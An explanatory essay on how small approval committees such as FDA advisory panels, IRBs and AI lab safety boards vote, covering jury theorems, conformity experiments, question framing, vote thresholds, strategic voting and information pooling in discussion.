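# Voting procedures and conformity pressure in small committees that approve high-risk technology

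## What approval committees decide and why members go along with the group

An approval committee is a group of roughly 3 to 20 people who vote on whether to permit a risky product, study or release, or who advise whoever decides. Governments, hospitals and companies set up such committees when a question is too technical for a single official and too serious to leave to the people who made the product. The members read a file, discuss it and vote. Psychologists and voting theorists have long studied what can go wrong during the vote when a member hears several colleagues contradict his or her private opinion. Their work bears on how a committee should vote, including in what order and whether anonymously.

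The best-documented approval committees are the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Each is a panel of outside experts that votes in public on questions the agency sets. The FDA (2026) recruits physicians, researchers, biostatisticians, patient advocates and consumer representatives. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, give eleven as the standard number of members. Absences and guest specialists usually put the number of voters between 6 and 18, and a non-voting representative of the drug industry also takes part. In July 2026, fifteen voters split 8 to 6, with one abstention, on whether to add two peptides to a list of drugs eligible for bulk compounding, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*.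 The vote doesn't bind the agency, but Urfalino and Costa report that the FDA follows the advice in 70% of cases, even though it only convenes panels for cases it finds delicate.

An institutional review board (IRB) is a US committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Federal rules require at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. At a full meeting, a majority of the members present must vote to approve a study. The institution's officials can't go ahead with a study that the IRB refused, but they can stop one that it approved.

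A lab safety board is a committee within or overseeing an AI company that assesses whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. These boards are newer, and their powers vary a lot. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in September 2024 that a four-person committee of its board of directors could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Other boards only advise the executives who decide.

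All of these committees can make two kinds of error. A wrong approval lets through something too dangerous, and a wrong refusal blocks something acceptable. Critics of the FDA count the painkiller Vioxx as a wrong approval. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, and the agency drew heavy criticism for misjudging its risks. A wrong refusal keeps a working drug from patients who need it, or stops a study that would have answered a useful question. Any committee can eliminate one kind of error by always approving or always refusing, so a low rate of wrong approvals doesn't by itself show that a committee judges well.

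### Why ask a group at all

The mathematical case for asking several people goes back to a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) opens with it. The theorem assumes that a question has a right answer and that each committee member has the same chance, above one half, of finding it. It also assumes that the members are independent, meaning that one member's being right makes no other member more or less likely to be right. Under these assumptions, a majority of an odd-sized committee is right more often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the committee grows.

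Take five members who are each right 70% of the time. All five are right with probability 0.7 to the fifth power, or 16.8%. Exactly four are right 36.0% of the time, since any of the five could be the one who errs. Exactly three are right 30.9% of the time. Each of these cases gives a correct majority, and together they come to 83.7%. For *n* members the general formula is

P(correct majority) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summing over every k greater than n/2,

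where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. With nine members the answer is 90.1%. That's a big improvement for four extra chairs, and nobody had to get any better at judging drugs.

If every member copies the first speaker, the committee is right exactly when the first speaker is right, which is 70% of the time, however many members it has. On a committee of five, two copiers are enough to have the same effect, because they and the first speaker form a majority. A committee of nine with two copiers is right 81.8% of the time, slightly less often than five independent people, though its tally would still look like nine separate opinions.

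Adding members to a committee can lead it to approve more dangerous drugs, even when each member is usually right. Suppose half the drugs are dangerous, and members recognize an acceptable drug 95% of the time but a dangerous one only 45% of the time. Each member is right 70% of the time on average, but wrong more often than right about the dangerous drugs. As a result, a majority of a five-member committee spots the danger 40.7% of the time, and a majority of a nine-member committee only 37.9%. This is why a common modern version of the Condorcet jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, requires members to be right more than half the time both when the right answer is yes and when it is no.

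Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret vote keeps members from copying each other, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their votes can also move together because they share evidence, training or methods, or even a noisy room. In July 2026 an FDA panel considered deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for the heart disease that comes with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and decided that the company hadn't proved a benefit, as Fidler (2026) reports in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*. In November the FDA itself turned the therapy down for the second time since 2025. It accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" that compromised the study findings, according to Wu (2026) in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*. The panel had already voted no, but if unsound data had looked more convincing, the same file could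 have misled every member at once, and no voting rule would have helped.

### Evidence and embarrassment

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons why a qualified adult might copy others. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is pressure to do what other people expect, which in a committee mostly means following others to avoid disapproval or embarrassment.

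A cardiologist on a drug panel might think a drug is too hard on the heart, then hear six colleagues vote yes. The cardiologist might decide that six competent people who read the same file are more likely to be right, and vote yes too, which is informational influence. Or the cardiologist might still be sure the drug is dangerous but vote yes for fear of being the one person who holds up a drug that patients in the audience came to plead for, which is normative influence. An observer would see the same yes vote in either case.

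Committees meet mainly so that members can learn from one another, so informational influence is not a problem in itself. It does harm when members count the same opinion more than once. If the second through sixth voters were following the first, the cardiologist who defers to all six is relying on one person's judgment while believing that six people reached it independently.

The difference between informational and normative influence matters because some remedies work mainly on one of them. A secret ballot takes away much of the embarrassment of dissenting, but a member who has already heard six others say yes can still treat their votes as evidence. Having all members vote before they hear anyone else's vote reduces both kinds of influence, because there are no earlier votes to learn from or defy. It probably doesn't remove normative influence completely, since a member who has sat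 through the discussion can guess which way the group leans and may know that the names will be released afterwards.

### One person against a wrong majority

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1956) tested how far people go along with a group that is plainly wrong. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and matched a line on one card with one of three lines on another, calling out their answers in order of seating. All but one were confederates secretly working for the experimenter. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer first. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer, off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. They didn't argue with him, and they had been told not to look at him or act surprised.

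The task was easy. Of 37 students who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, 35 made no mistakes. Among the 123 subjects who faced the false majority, 36.8% of the answers on the rigged rounds were wrong. This percentage counts answers rather than people, and people differed enormously. Twenty-nine subjects never yielded, six yielded all twelve times, and the median subject yielded three times. Asch stressed that most answers stayed correct.

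Subjects were also fairly consistent. In a longer version with 36 rigged rounds and 19 subjects, nobody who held out for the first eight rounds gave in later. If committee members behave the same way, the same few people may do most of the yielding from one meeting to the next, though a single classroom session is weak evidence for that.

A majority doesn't need to be large to produce conformity. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) reports that subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and that increasing the number to as many as fifteen added almost nothing. A single truthful ally cut errors to about a quarter of the rate without one. This is a problem for small committees, since even a committee of five can have a majority of three or four.

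In interviews afterwards, some of those who yielded said they had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right", which is a clear case of informational influence. Others went along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results, or because they thought the disagreement revealed a deficiency in themselves that they had to hide. Both of these reasons sound normative. All the subjects who yielded underestimated how often they had done so. Interviews with committee members may therefore understate conformity too.

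Deutsch and Gerard then modified the experiment to separate the two influences. Each of the 101 New York University students judged two series of lines, which included 24 rigged rounds. Students who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction. Other students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, so that in principle nobody could tell whose answer was whose. They averaged 5.92 errors, only about a sixth fewer.

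Writing an answer down first reduced errors far more. Students who wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper before hearing the others made an average of 1.67 errors face to face, even though they didn't sign the sheet and the experimenter didn't collect it. Part of this effect may be social. In the anonymous condition, students who wrote on a toy pad and wiped it clean after every round made 3.90 errors, against 1.37 for those who used ordinary paper. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that people with a lasting record behaved as if somebody might read it.

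The result that seems most uncomfortable for approval committees came from another anonymous condition, in which students were told that they belonged to a group and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win tickets to a Broadway play. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, these students averaged 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as in the other anonymous condition, and were wrong in about half of the rigged rounds. Seven of the fifteen mentioned, without prompting, feeling an obligation to the other members. A committee that thinks of itself as a team with a record to protect is in a somewhat similar position.

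Each of these groups had only 11 to 15 students, and many in the button condition didn't realize that nobody could identify them. Asch also tried a version in which the subject wrote his answers while everyone else spoke, and the error rate fell to 12.5%, about a third of the usual level. That version had 14 subjects, who had supposedly arrived late and so weren't fully part of the group, which may also have reduced their errors. Privacy therefore removed a sixth of the errors in the button experiment and around two thirds in the written one. It's hard to say which is closer to the true effect.

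### Does it still happen?

Asch's 1950s finding that people often go along with a group's wrong answer still holds, at least among students. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people on the University of Bern campus and put each of them in a room with five confederates. When the confederates deliberately gave a wrong answer, 33% of participants' answers were wrong, very close to Asch's figure. The paper also cites a review of 44 earlier replications in which the average was lower, at 25%.

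Franzen and Mader then tested whether people conform merely because nothing is at stake. They paid a randomly chosen half of the subjects one Swiss franc for each correct answer. This helped somewhat, with an error rate of 25% in the paid group. One franc is a small sum, though, and they leave open whether a larger one would help more.

Earlier research on how payment affects conformity has mixed results. The most relevant study seems to be one by Baron and colleagues, described in Franzen and Mader's review. It had 90 people identify figures they had seen, in the presence of two confederates who gave wrong answers. A chance to win $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This makes sense if the influence is informational, because a person who badly wants to be right and can't tell what's right will rely on the others. The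 study was small, but if the pattern is real, high stakes won't make a drug panel's members more independent on difficult cases, which are the ones the FDA convenes panels for.

The replication also tested opinions. Subjects heard the confederates give unanimous answers to five political questions, with the direction of the answers assigned at random, and then answered aloud. More power for trade unions was supported by 72% of subjects when the group favored it and 29% when the group didn't. For more power for the employers' association, the figures were 44% and 6%. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. One simple interpretation is that about 38% of subjects repeated whatever they heard and the rest answered as they would have alone. This can't be checked because no group answered in private. The questions were also fairly general, and the students may never have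 thought about them much. Their spoken answers may not have been what they believed.

Choosing members who will resist group pressure doesn't look like an easy solution either. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for social approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness predicted who would resist across the whole sample, and they want even that result replicated before anyone relies on it.

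### Students judging lines and experts judging risk

The obvious objection is that a student who misjudges a line among strangers is very different from a toxicologist who misjudges a drug, because the toxicologist has years of training and a reputation to lose. More importantly, the majority in these experiments was lying. Members of a real committee are usually trying to get it right, so a member who changes sides after hearing the others may well be correcting a mistake.

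Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the problem. The students could see the right answer, but panel members can't see how many people a drug will harm. Deutsch and Gerard found that students made more errors when judging the lines from memory than with the lines in view (2.60 against 2.20 per series), a difference in the expected direction. But ambiguity doesn't reliably increase conformity. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, an experiment by Mallinson and Hatemi, mentions earlier work in which a more ambiguous task gave mixed results.

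Asch's subjects were mostly strangers, but that may matter less than it seems. At one of the three colleges where he worked, the confederates were often acquaintances and sometimes friends of the subject, and the error rate there (33.4%) didn't differ significantly from the rates at the other two. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina by Ušto and colleagues, who found more conformity when the majority belonged to the subject's own group. If that carries over to approval committees, a cardiologist would find it harder to defy fellow cardiologists than outsiders.

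Members of real committees talk to each other, which the line experiments did not allow. Mallinson and Hatemi came closer to a committee meeting by having people discuss a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. After the discussion, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of people who only received written information against their view. But the sample was just 58 people, and a discussion contains arguments as well as pressure, so some of the 38% may have been persuaded by a good point.

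Better evidence would have to come from real committees, but agreement alone would not show conformity. Urfalino and Costa collected 38 FDA votes, of which 17 (45%) were unanimous. Nine independent members who are each right 70% of the time would all agree in only about 4% of votes. Conformity could explain the difference, but so could easy questions or members having all read the same briefing.

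An investigator would ideally compare members' final votes with private judgements they wrote down before the discussion. Failing that, the investigator could study a committee that changed its voting procedure while the rest of its work stayed much the same, as FDA panels roughly did in 2007 when they stopped voting one after another. A committee that drew its voting order by lot would be better still, because the order in which members heard each other's votes would be random. None of this would show whether more independent members make better decisions or just more divided ones. That would require following the approved drugs for years to see which ones hurt people. Wrong refusals would still be harder to detect, since a drug that never reaches the market leaves little record of the good it would have done.

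## Framing the question and setting the number of votes needed

Someone has to decide whether a committee votes at all. An FDA panel could discuss a drug in public and leave the agency to draw its own conclusions. Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner under President Biden, wanted more meetings like that. According to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*, he objected to "gladiator votes", which reduce a day of expert discussion to a yes or no on one question. The background was the FDA's 2021 approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that its panel had voted against.

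Some of Califf's own senior officials disagreed in public. At a conference in February 2024, Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs, argued that members who vote have to explain why they voted yes or no. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that Richard Pazdur, who ran the agency's cancer center, said companies "hear what they want to hear" in meetings with FDA reviewers and that a vote gives clarity. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Comments at the FDA’s Public Meeting*, also urged the agency to keep voting questions or even add more. Califf told the Senate in May 2024 that the FDA wouldn't do away with votes altogether, BioWorld reported.

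In interviews for the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 30 current and former panel members rated how crucial it was to vote on products, and 87% gave the top score of five. This isn't strong evidence that votes help the FDA, because people tend to value their own vote.

A better argument for voting is that without a tally, somebody has to judge which way the panel leaned, and will probably give more weight to a confident member who spoke for ten minutes than to a quiet member who spoke for one. Califf still has a point, because a yes or no doesn't show how sure a member is. One compromise is a 1992 proposal, described by Urfalino and Costa, that panel members vote on a scale, for example from one to nine. The Institute of Medicine committee that considered it was intrigued but found it "too novel and formalistic", and preferred votes that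 forced members to make up their minds. It's not obvious why the FDA couldn't ask for both a vote and a rating.

### FDA practice in 2025 and 2026

Under President Trump, the dispute moved from the votes to whether the panels should meet at all. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said that the agency "would like to get away" from convening experts to vote on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Tidmarsh considered such meetings redundant because the FDA had started publishing its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, seems clearly right in his reply that a letter explains a decision the agency has already made, while a panel gives its advice beforehand.

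The FDA held 14 advisory committee meetings in 2025, down from 38 the year before, according to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. The investment bank Jefferies used a narrower count and found seven. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the agency went against the panel in three of those seven cases, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024, though seven cases are too few to establish a trend.

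FDA panels began voting again in 2026. A panel on two cancer drugs met on May 1, and FDA commissioner Marty Makary, who had cut back the meetings, left the same month. In June a panel unanimously backed Moderna's flu vaccine (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In late July another panel voted 9 to 3 against deramiocel, the Duchenne therapy, and a day later a panel voted 10 to 3 for a melanoma drug that the FDA had already rejected twice (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). By September the FDA was recruiting new voting members and calling the committees a cornerstone of its work.

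It's hard to say whether this will last. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner at the time of the recruitment drive, submitted a resignation effective December 4, and that the health department named Sara Brenner to replace him. An agency that can choose whether to ask for a vote can avoid asking when it expects an unwelcome answer.

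### What are the members voting on?

The deramiocel vote shows how much a vote depends on the question asked. The FDA asked whether there was substantial evidence that the therapy works for heart disease in Duchenne patients. According to the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2026), members also acknowledged promising data on how well patients could use their arms. A member who thought deramiocel helped patients' arms and was worth its risks could therefore consistently vote no.

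Horak's *FDA advisers reject evidence for Duchenne heart therapy* reports two complaints from Capricor, the manufacturer. The company said that the question covered a narrower use than it had applied for, and that the panel never voted on the overall balance of benefits and risks. Capricor had an obvious interest in explaining the result away, and the agency's slides for the meeting, FDA's *BLA 125842 Deramiocel (CAP-1002)* (2026), list heart disease in Duchenne patients as the proposed use. The complaint about the missing vote is more convincing, because a drug can work and still not be worth its risks.

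Combining two questions in one vote causes another problem. Suppose a committee of seven has to decide whether a drug is safe and effective. Three members think it's both, two think it's safe but ineffective, and two think it's effective but unsafe. If they vote on safety and effectiveness separately, the drug passes both votes 5 to 2. If they vote once on whether it is "safe and effective", it fails 4 to 3. The results differ even though no member has changed their mind or been inconsistent. Whoever chooses the format can therefore determine the result, so a committee should settle in advance whether the separate votes or the overall vote will decide the matter.

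The wording of the question also determines which side benefits when evidence is weak. In November 2006 the FDA asked a panel whether the available data demonstrated that the painkiller Celebrex was safe for children with juvenile rheumatoid arthritis. One member voted no but added that the data didn't demonstrate that it was unsafe either. If the FDA had asked whether the data showed Celebrex to be unsafe, this member would presumably have voted no again, and the same opinion would have counted in the drug's favor. Asking whether a product "raises concerns" can also bias the vote, since nearly every effective drug raises some. A committee can reduce the ambiguity by specifying the harm and how much of it would be unacceptable.

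Careful wording helps little if members answer a different question from the one they were asked. Until July 2007, FDA panel members voted aloud and often added a few words. In the transcripts of 38 panel votes, Urfalino and Costa found a type of answer they call "yes, but", in which the member approves something other than what the FDA had asked about.

In February 2005 a panel voted 17 to 15 to let the withdrawn painkiller Vioxx back on the market. One of the 17 approved only a lower dose, one approved it only for children, and two said yes "with restrictions" that they didn't specify. Without these four votes, the count would have been 15 to 13 against.

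In the Celebrex vote, the panel officially voted 8 to 7 against, with one abstention, but four of the seven yes votes covered only short-term use. Another member, Dr. Morris, asked whether the answer could be yes for the short term and no for the long term. The chair wanted a plain yes or no, so Morris voted no. Urfalino and Costa argue that Morris and those four members had given the same answer, and that counting it as a no each time would have made the result 12 to 3.

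Some of these answers may reflect conformity. In 2003 all 12 members of a panel voted yes to dismissing a side effect of Ariflo, a lung drug, as a safety concern. One of them thought everyone's answer should really be no, with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". This vote looks the same as the other 11 in the official count.

"Yes, but" answers changed the outcome of only one of the 38 votes, the one on Vioxx, mainly because panels rarely split so closely. Even then, the FDA didn't encourage Merck to bring the drug back. Since 2007 members have voted silently and explained themselves afterwards, so they can no longer change the question while answering it. But a member who would accept a drug only at a lower dose still has to choose between yes and no. Collecting such conditions during the discussion and voting separately on the common ones would help,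 which is roughly what Morris asked for.

### How many yes votes to require

Once the question is clear, the committee needs a threshold, the number of yes votes required for approval. A higher threshold makes the committee less likely to approve a dangerous product but more likely to reject an acceptable one. The table shows this tradeoff for seven independent members who vote for what they believe and are each right 80% of the time, whether the product is dangerous or acceptable.

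| Yes votes needed | Dangerous products approved | Acceptable products refused |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.04% | 42.3% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.001% | 79.0% |

If a seven-member committee needs five votes to approve a product, for example, it will approve a dangerous one only if at least five members misjudge it. It will refuse an acceptable one if just three members misjudge it, which happens far more often.

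The best threshold depends on how bad a wrong approval is compared with a wrong refusal. Suppose that half of all products are dangerous. Raising the threshold from four votes to five prevents 2.9 wrong approvals per hundred dangerous products and adds 11.5 wrong refusals per hundred acceptable ones. This is justified if a wrong approval is more than four times as bad as a wrong refusal. Going from five to six is justified only if it is more than 64 times as bad, and requiring all seven only if it is more than 1,024 times as bad. A ratio of 1,024 is hard to justify for an ordinary painkiller but might be too low for an experiment that could start a pandemic.

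The 0.001% figure also depends heavily on members making their errors independently. If one dangerous product in a hundred comes with a file so misleading that it fools every member, the committee will wrongly approve at least 1% of dangerous products, whatever the threshold. A very high threshold therefore gives less protection than the table suggests, and the committee still wrongly refuses safe products.

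### Why unanimity can backfire

The table assumes that members vote the same way whatever the threshold. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) challenged this assumption for juries, and its argument also applies to approval committees. The argument depends on the idea of a pivotal vote, one that changes the outcome.

The same seven members now need a unanimous vote to approve a product. Half of the products are dangerous, both errors are equally bad, and the members don't discuss the case before voting. One member privately thinks the product is dangerous. This member's vote matters only if the other six all vote yes, because a single no is enough to refuse the product. If those six are voting for what they believe, there are six favorable assessments against one unfavorable one. Each favorable assessment multiplies the odds that the product is acceptable by four, and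 the unfavorable one divides them by four. The odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favor of the product, so the doubtful member should vote yes.

Imagining the one situation in which their vote would decide the outcome is enough to make a careful committee member vote against their own assessment, even if they haven't heard anyone else's vote and aren't afraid of embarrassment.

The other six can reason in the same way, of course. If everybody always votes yes, six yes votes are no evidence of anything, and the doubtful member should go back to voting no. The stable outcome is in between. Let *s* be the probability that a member with an unfavorable assessment votes yes anyway. Each member then votes yes with probability 0.8 + 0.2*s* when the product is acceptable and 0.2 + 0.8*s* when it is dangerous. A doubtful member has no reason to prefer either vote when six yes votes exactly cancel out his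 or her own assessment:

((0.8 + 0.2*s*) / (0.2 + 0.8*s*))^6 = 4

This gives *s* = 0.68, so doubtful members vote yes about two thirds of the time. The committee then approves 12.5% of dangerous products and refuses 37.2% of acceptable ones. Under a simple majority, both error rates fall to 3.3%, and members have no reason to vote against their own assessment.

A committee that considers both errors equally bad might never choose unanimity, so suppose that a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal. Under unanimity, strategic members approve 0.5% of dangerous products and refuse 63% of acceptable ones. With a threshold of five, they also approve 0.5% of dangerous products but refuse only 14.8% of acceptable ones, and they can again safely vote for what they believe. In this example, requiring seven votes instead of five barely changes how many dangerous products are approved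 and quadruples the wrong refusals.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer also proved that when conviction requires a unanimous vote, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant doesn't shrink to zero as the jury grows. If conviction requires any fixed share of votes below 100%, the probabilities of convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one both shrink to zero.

### Do people vote this way?

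Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory of strategic voting with groups of three and six people. Each person privately saw a colored ball that pointed to the correct answer 70% of the time, and the group then voted under majority rule or unanimity. Under unanimity, many people voted strategically, and those whose ball pointed to the equivalent of innocence voted to convict between a third and a half of the time.

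The groups, however, made fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. One likely reason is that people make mistakes and don't all reason strategically, and under unanimity a single stray vote to acquit blocks a conviction. The experiment therefore supports the theory's account of individual voters much better than its warning about wrong approvals.

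Discussion weakens the warning further. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without discussion before the vote. The rules produced clearly different results without discussion, roughly as the theory predicts, but discussion shrank the differences a lot and improved decisions under every rule. Participants mostly told the others what they had seen, so they all had much the same information when they voted and didn't need to guess what a colleague's yes might mean.

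Real committees talk, which suggests that the threshold matters less for them than the calculations imply. But a toxicologist's doubts about a drug are harder to put into words than the color of a ball, and voicing them might annoy people. If members keep quiet about their doubts, the committee is partly in the same position as one that votes without discussion.

Committees can also have a separate threshold for ending the discussion. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, fitted a model to the transcripts of FDA panel meetings from 2007 to 2020. They assumed that a simple majority decided the vote, and estimated that nearly all members, most commonly every member, had to be willing to stop asking questions before the panel voted. This combination seems sensible, since one doubtful member can prolong the discussion but can't veto the drug.

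When Canen and Iaryczower simulated a looser rule for ending the discussion, such as a simple majority or two thirds, some panels did better and others worse. Halving or eliminating discussion time usually made recommendations much less accurate. The model assumes that members have no private information. It also estimates which recommendations were correct, so nobody has checked them against patients' later outcomes. Still, the results suggest that protecting time for questions matters more than adjusting the number of votes needed to end discussion.

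### Abstentions, empty chairs and ties

Abstentions used to be very rare on FDA panels. Urfalino and Costa counted 4 among 737 individual votes (0.5%) before the 2007 reform and 51 among 1,236 (4.1%) afterwards. They suspect that some members who would once have said "yes, but" now abstain or vote no. This is plausible, though the reform changed several things at once.

Members can also pressure abstainers. When the 2005 panel first voted on Bextra, a related painkiller, one member objected to the number of abstentions. The panel later voted again because two answers had been unclear, and ten members changed their votes. Abstentions fell, and the majority for keeping the drug on the market shrank.

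An abstention has the same effect as a no when approval requires a majority of the members present, but not when it requires a majority of the yes and no votes. IRBs use the first rule, so a study fails if nine members attend and the vote is 4 to 3 in favor with two abstentions, because four is less than half of nine. The study would have passed if the board had counted only yes and no votes. It would also have passed if the two abstainers had left the room before the vote, since four is a majority of seven, provided that the board still had a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. An IRB's quorum is more than half of its members, including at least one non-scientist.

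An absence can make a voting rule stricter or looser, depending on whether the rule requires a fixed number of yes votes or a share of the members present. Suppose that the seven-member committee from the table requires five yes votes and one member is ill. It now needs five out of six, and wrong refusals rise from 14.8% to 34.5%. If the rule is instead two thirds of those present, the committee needs only four out of six, and wrong approvals rise from 0.5% to 1.7%. A committee that often has absences should either appoint substitutes or calculate how strict its rule is at each level of attendance.

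A six-member committee can also tie, which happens in 8.2% of cases if each member is right 80% of the time. If a tie means refusal, the committee wrongly approves 1.7% of dangerous products and wrongly refuses 9.9% of acceptable ones. If a tie means approval, the two figures swap. The rule on ties can therefore matter as much as adding a vote to the threshold. On an FDA panel, a tie has no formal consequence because the agency makes the decision.

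The most important rule may be what happens when neither side reaches the threshold. A new drug stays off the market until somebody approves it, so indecision works like a refusal, but a drug already on sale stays there until somebody acts. The final Bextra vote was 17 to 13 for keeping it on the market, with two abstentions. The same vote would have gone against Bextra if keeping it had required two thirds, and clearly in its favor if withdrawing it had required two thirds. The FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw the drug a few weeks later anyway. For an AI model, the equivalent question is whether a release goes ahead if the lab's safety board hasn't reached a decision by the planned date.

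Refusals are often less final than approvals, too. FDA Law Blog's *The FDA AdComm Reboot* describes how the FDA rejected deramiocel in July 2025 and Capricor came back with data from a larger trial. New evidence is a good reason to look again. But if a company could resubmit a dangerous product unchanged to a new committee of seven each time, the probability that a simple majority would approve it at least once in three attempts would be 9.7%, up from 3.3% for a single attempt. Requiring five votes would reduce the three-attempt probability to 1.4%. Committees that allow resubmissions therefore have a reason to set a higher threshold or require new evidence before they vote again.

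## Collecting private judgements before and during the discussion

A committee that has agreed on a question and a threshold usually talks before voting because its members know different things. The statistician on a drug panel may have noticed that the sickest patients dropped out of the trial, while the cardiologist remembers a similar drug that disturbed the heart's rhythm. Discussion gives everyone a chance to learn both facts before voting. In experiments, groups often waste that chance, largely because of the opinions members already hold when the discussion starts.

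### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three members have to decide whether to approve a drug, and there are eleven equally important facts about it. Four favor approval and seven favor refusal, so a committee that knew everything should refuse. All three members know the four favorable facts but only one of the unfavorable ones. Each member also knows two of the other six unfavorable facts, which neither of the others knows.

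| | Facts for approval | Facts against approval |
|---|---|---|
| Each member before the meeting | 4 (all shared) | 3 (1 shared, 2 known to nobody else) |
| The three members together | 4 | 7 |

Each member counts four reasons to approve and three to refuse, and arrives leaning towards approval. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no member can see the better option from their own facts. The numbers come from an abstract example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985).

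One member could keep this committee from making the wrong decision by mentioning both of the facts that nobody else knows. The other two would then count five reasons against and four in favor, and the committee would refuse by 2 to 1.

Stasser and Titus gave two reasons why discussion often doesn't bring out everything the members know. The first is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows, a fact that everyone knows comes up 65.7% of the time on a committee of three and 97.2% of the time on a committee of ten. A fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time on either committee. The second reason is that people tend to argue for what they already prefer. A toxicologist who leans towards approval will probably talk about the four favorable facts and may never mention the two worrying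 ones.

To test this, Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. One candidate had more of the qualities that other students had rated as desirable. When every member read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose this candidate. When the experimenters split the candidate's good points among the members, only 18% of 38 groups did, although the members of each group together still had all the information and knew that the others might have read different facts.

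*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. More discussion doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), three-person groups spent more of their discussion on facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

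Across all of Stasser and Titus's four-person groups, a candidate whom at least three members preferred beforehand won 30 times out of 31. If approval committees behaved like this, a 4 to 3 majority in favor would usually gain a fifth vote during the discussion, so a threshold of five votes out of seven would offer less protection than it seems to. In the previous section's example, where each member is right 80% of the time, the committee would then approve 3.3% of dangerous products instead of 0.5%. The effect is probably weaker in real committees, since the students had to agree on a candidate and had no particular expertise to defend.

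Sharing all the facts doesn't completely solve the problem either, because people who already have a preference tend to give more weight to facts that fit it. Experiments on this effect suggest that almost half of groups would still miss the best option in a hidden profile even if their members exchanged everything they knew.

### Why a mild yes can become a strong yes

Discussion can also make a group's opinion more extreme. In his MIT master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner (1961) tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. First alone and then as a group, people advised imaginary characters choosing between a safe option and a riskier one with a bigger payoff. The groups usually recommended more risk than their members had, on average, when alone. Psychologists named this the "risky shift".

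The name "risky shift" turned out to be misleading, because researchers soon wrote dilemmas on which discussion made people more cautious. In one, a father of two with a low-paying job considers selling his life insurance to buy a speculative stock. Most people were wary of this before they discussed it and warier afterwards. Discussion generally strengthens whichever way the members already lean on average, a pattern called group polarization.

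There are two main explanations. According to persuasive arguments theory, members of a group that leans towards yes know more arguments for yes than for no, so each mostly hears new reasons to agree. According to social comparison theory, people like to hold the view their group admires at least as firmly as everyone else does. A member who thought they were unusually supportive of patient access may discover that the others are just as supportive, and become more supportive still.

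Both explanations have experimental support. People shift their views when they hear arguments without learning who holds which position. They also shift, though usually less, when they learn others' positions without hearing any arguments. Arguments seem to matter more on questions of fact, and others' positions seem to matter more on questions of value. An approval committee faces both kinds of question, such as whether a drug damages the liver and whether that damage is worth accepting.

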